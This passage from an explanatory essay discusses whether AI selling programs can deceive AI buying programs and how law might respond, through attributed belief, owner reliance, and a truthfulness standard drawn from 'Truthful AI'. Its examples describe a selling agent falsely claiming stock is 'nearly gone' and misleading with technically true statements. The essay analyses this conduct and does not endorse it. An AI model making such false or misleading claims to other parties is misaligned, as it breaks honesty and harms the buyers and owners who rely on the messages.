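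A court or a developer could instead treat every buying program as if it had beliefs. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law already treats intention this way. In their view, legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and courts have long attributed it to companies, which have no minds. They think courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without claiming that the system is conscious or has rights. Treating belief the same way would cover the phrase-matcher, but the word "belief" would then only record a decision that sellers should not send the program false messages, and would no longer describe anything in the program.

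### Counting the people behind the program

One could instead say that the seller deceives the program's owner. If she never reads the program's log, she has no belief about the warehouse, but she may still believe something more general, such as that her program is paying sensible prices. The seller's message can make that belief false or keep her from finding out that it is false. But she might not have that belief either. She could expect some sellers to cheat and accept the losses rather than check, or she could have forgotten that the program is still running.

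The law could still attribute the program's reliance to its owner. Gervais and Nay point out that American statutes on electronic contracts already recognise agreements that programs make without a human reviewing them at the time. The owner's decision to use the program for buying provides the intention a contract needs, so she must pay the $120 even though she never thought about this particular part. It would be one-sided to treat the program's acceptance as hers when the seller wants its money but not when she complains about the message that led to it.

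This works for both versions of the purchasing program, because how the program reached its decision doesn't matter. But it produces some odd results. Suppose the owner saw 4,000 parts on the warehouse shelves that morning but didn't tell her program. If the program's reliance counts as hers, the seller has deceived her about something she knows. She still lost $20 because of a false message, so compensating her seems right, but it is hard to call her deceived.

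There may also be no person closely overseeing the program. Gervais and Nay note that, under the law of several US states, an AI system can run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If that company's purchasing program overpays, the loss falls on the company, which has no more of a mind than the program does.

### Requiring true statements whatever the audience

The remaining approach ignores the target, as English fraud law does, but applies to the AI system itself. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish an honest system, which states what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids stating falsehoods. They propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. They prefer truthfulness as a standard partly because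 one can check a statement against the warehouse without first working out what the seller believes.

Evans and colleagues were mainly concerned with what AI systems tell people, but their standard does not require a human audience. If a selling program writes "nearly gone" about a full warehouse, the statement is false whether the recipient is a person, a program that holds degrees of belief or a program that only matches phrases. The standard also covers a seller that never checks its stock records but could easily have done so. It would apply as well to the unsupported claims about data-collection tools that Tang and colleagues found in their simulated markets, and no one would have to establish what the buyers believed.

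However, some false statements to programs are harmless or even useful. A company may leave a fake password file on its network to catch intruders' software. Researchers who want to know whether a buying program can hold a false belief have to tell it that 3 items are left when there are 4,000. A rule against deceiving programs would need exceptions for such cases, and the people who run a program could permit tests on it. A developer might also allow bluffing in games where all the players expect it.

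A truth rule also misses signals that aren't statements. The Peraire-Bueno brothers' bait purchases weren't claims that could be true or false. A seller can also mislead with a true statement, such as "only three left on this shelf" when there are thousands more in the next room. The program with a credence might raise *c* as much as it would after a lie.

The Fraud Act covers this kind of message because a misleading representation can count as false. Whether a message is misleading need not depend on what the target believes. Contract law often judges people's words by what they would reasonably convey, whatever either side privately thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case that Gervais and Nay discuss, a man had to sell his farm although he claimed to have signed the agreement as a joke. A rule for selling agents could likewise judge "only three left on this shelf" by what a reasonable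 buyer would conclude from it. The result would be the same for both purchasing programs, even if neither could distinguish a shelf from a warehouse.
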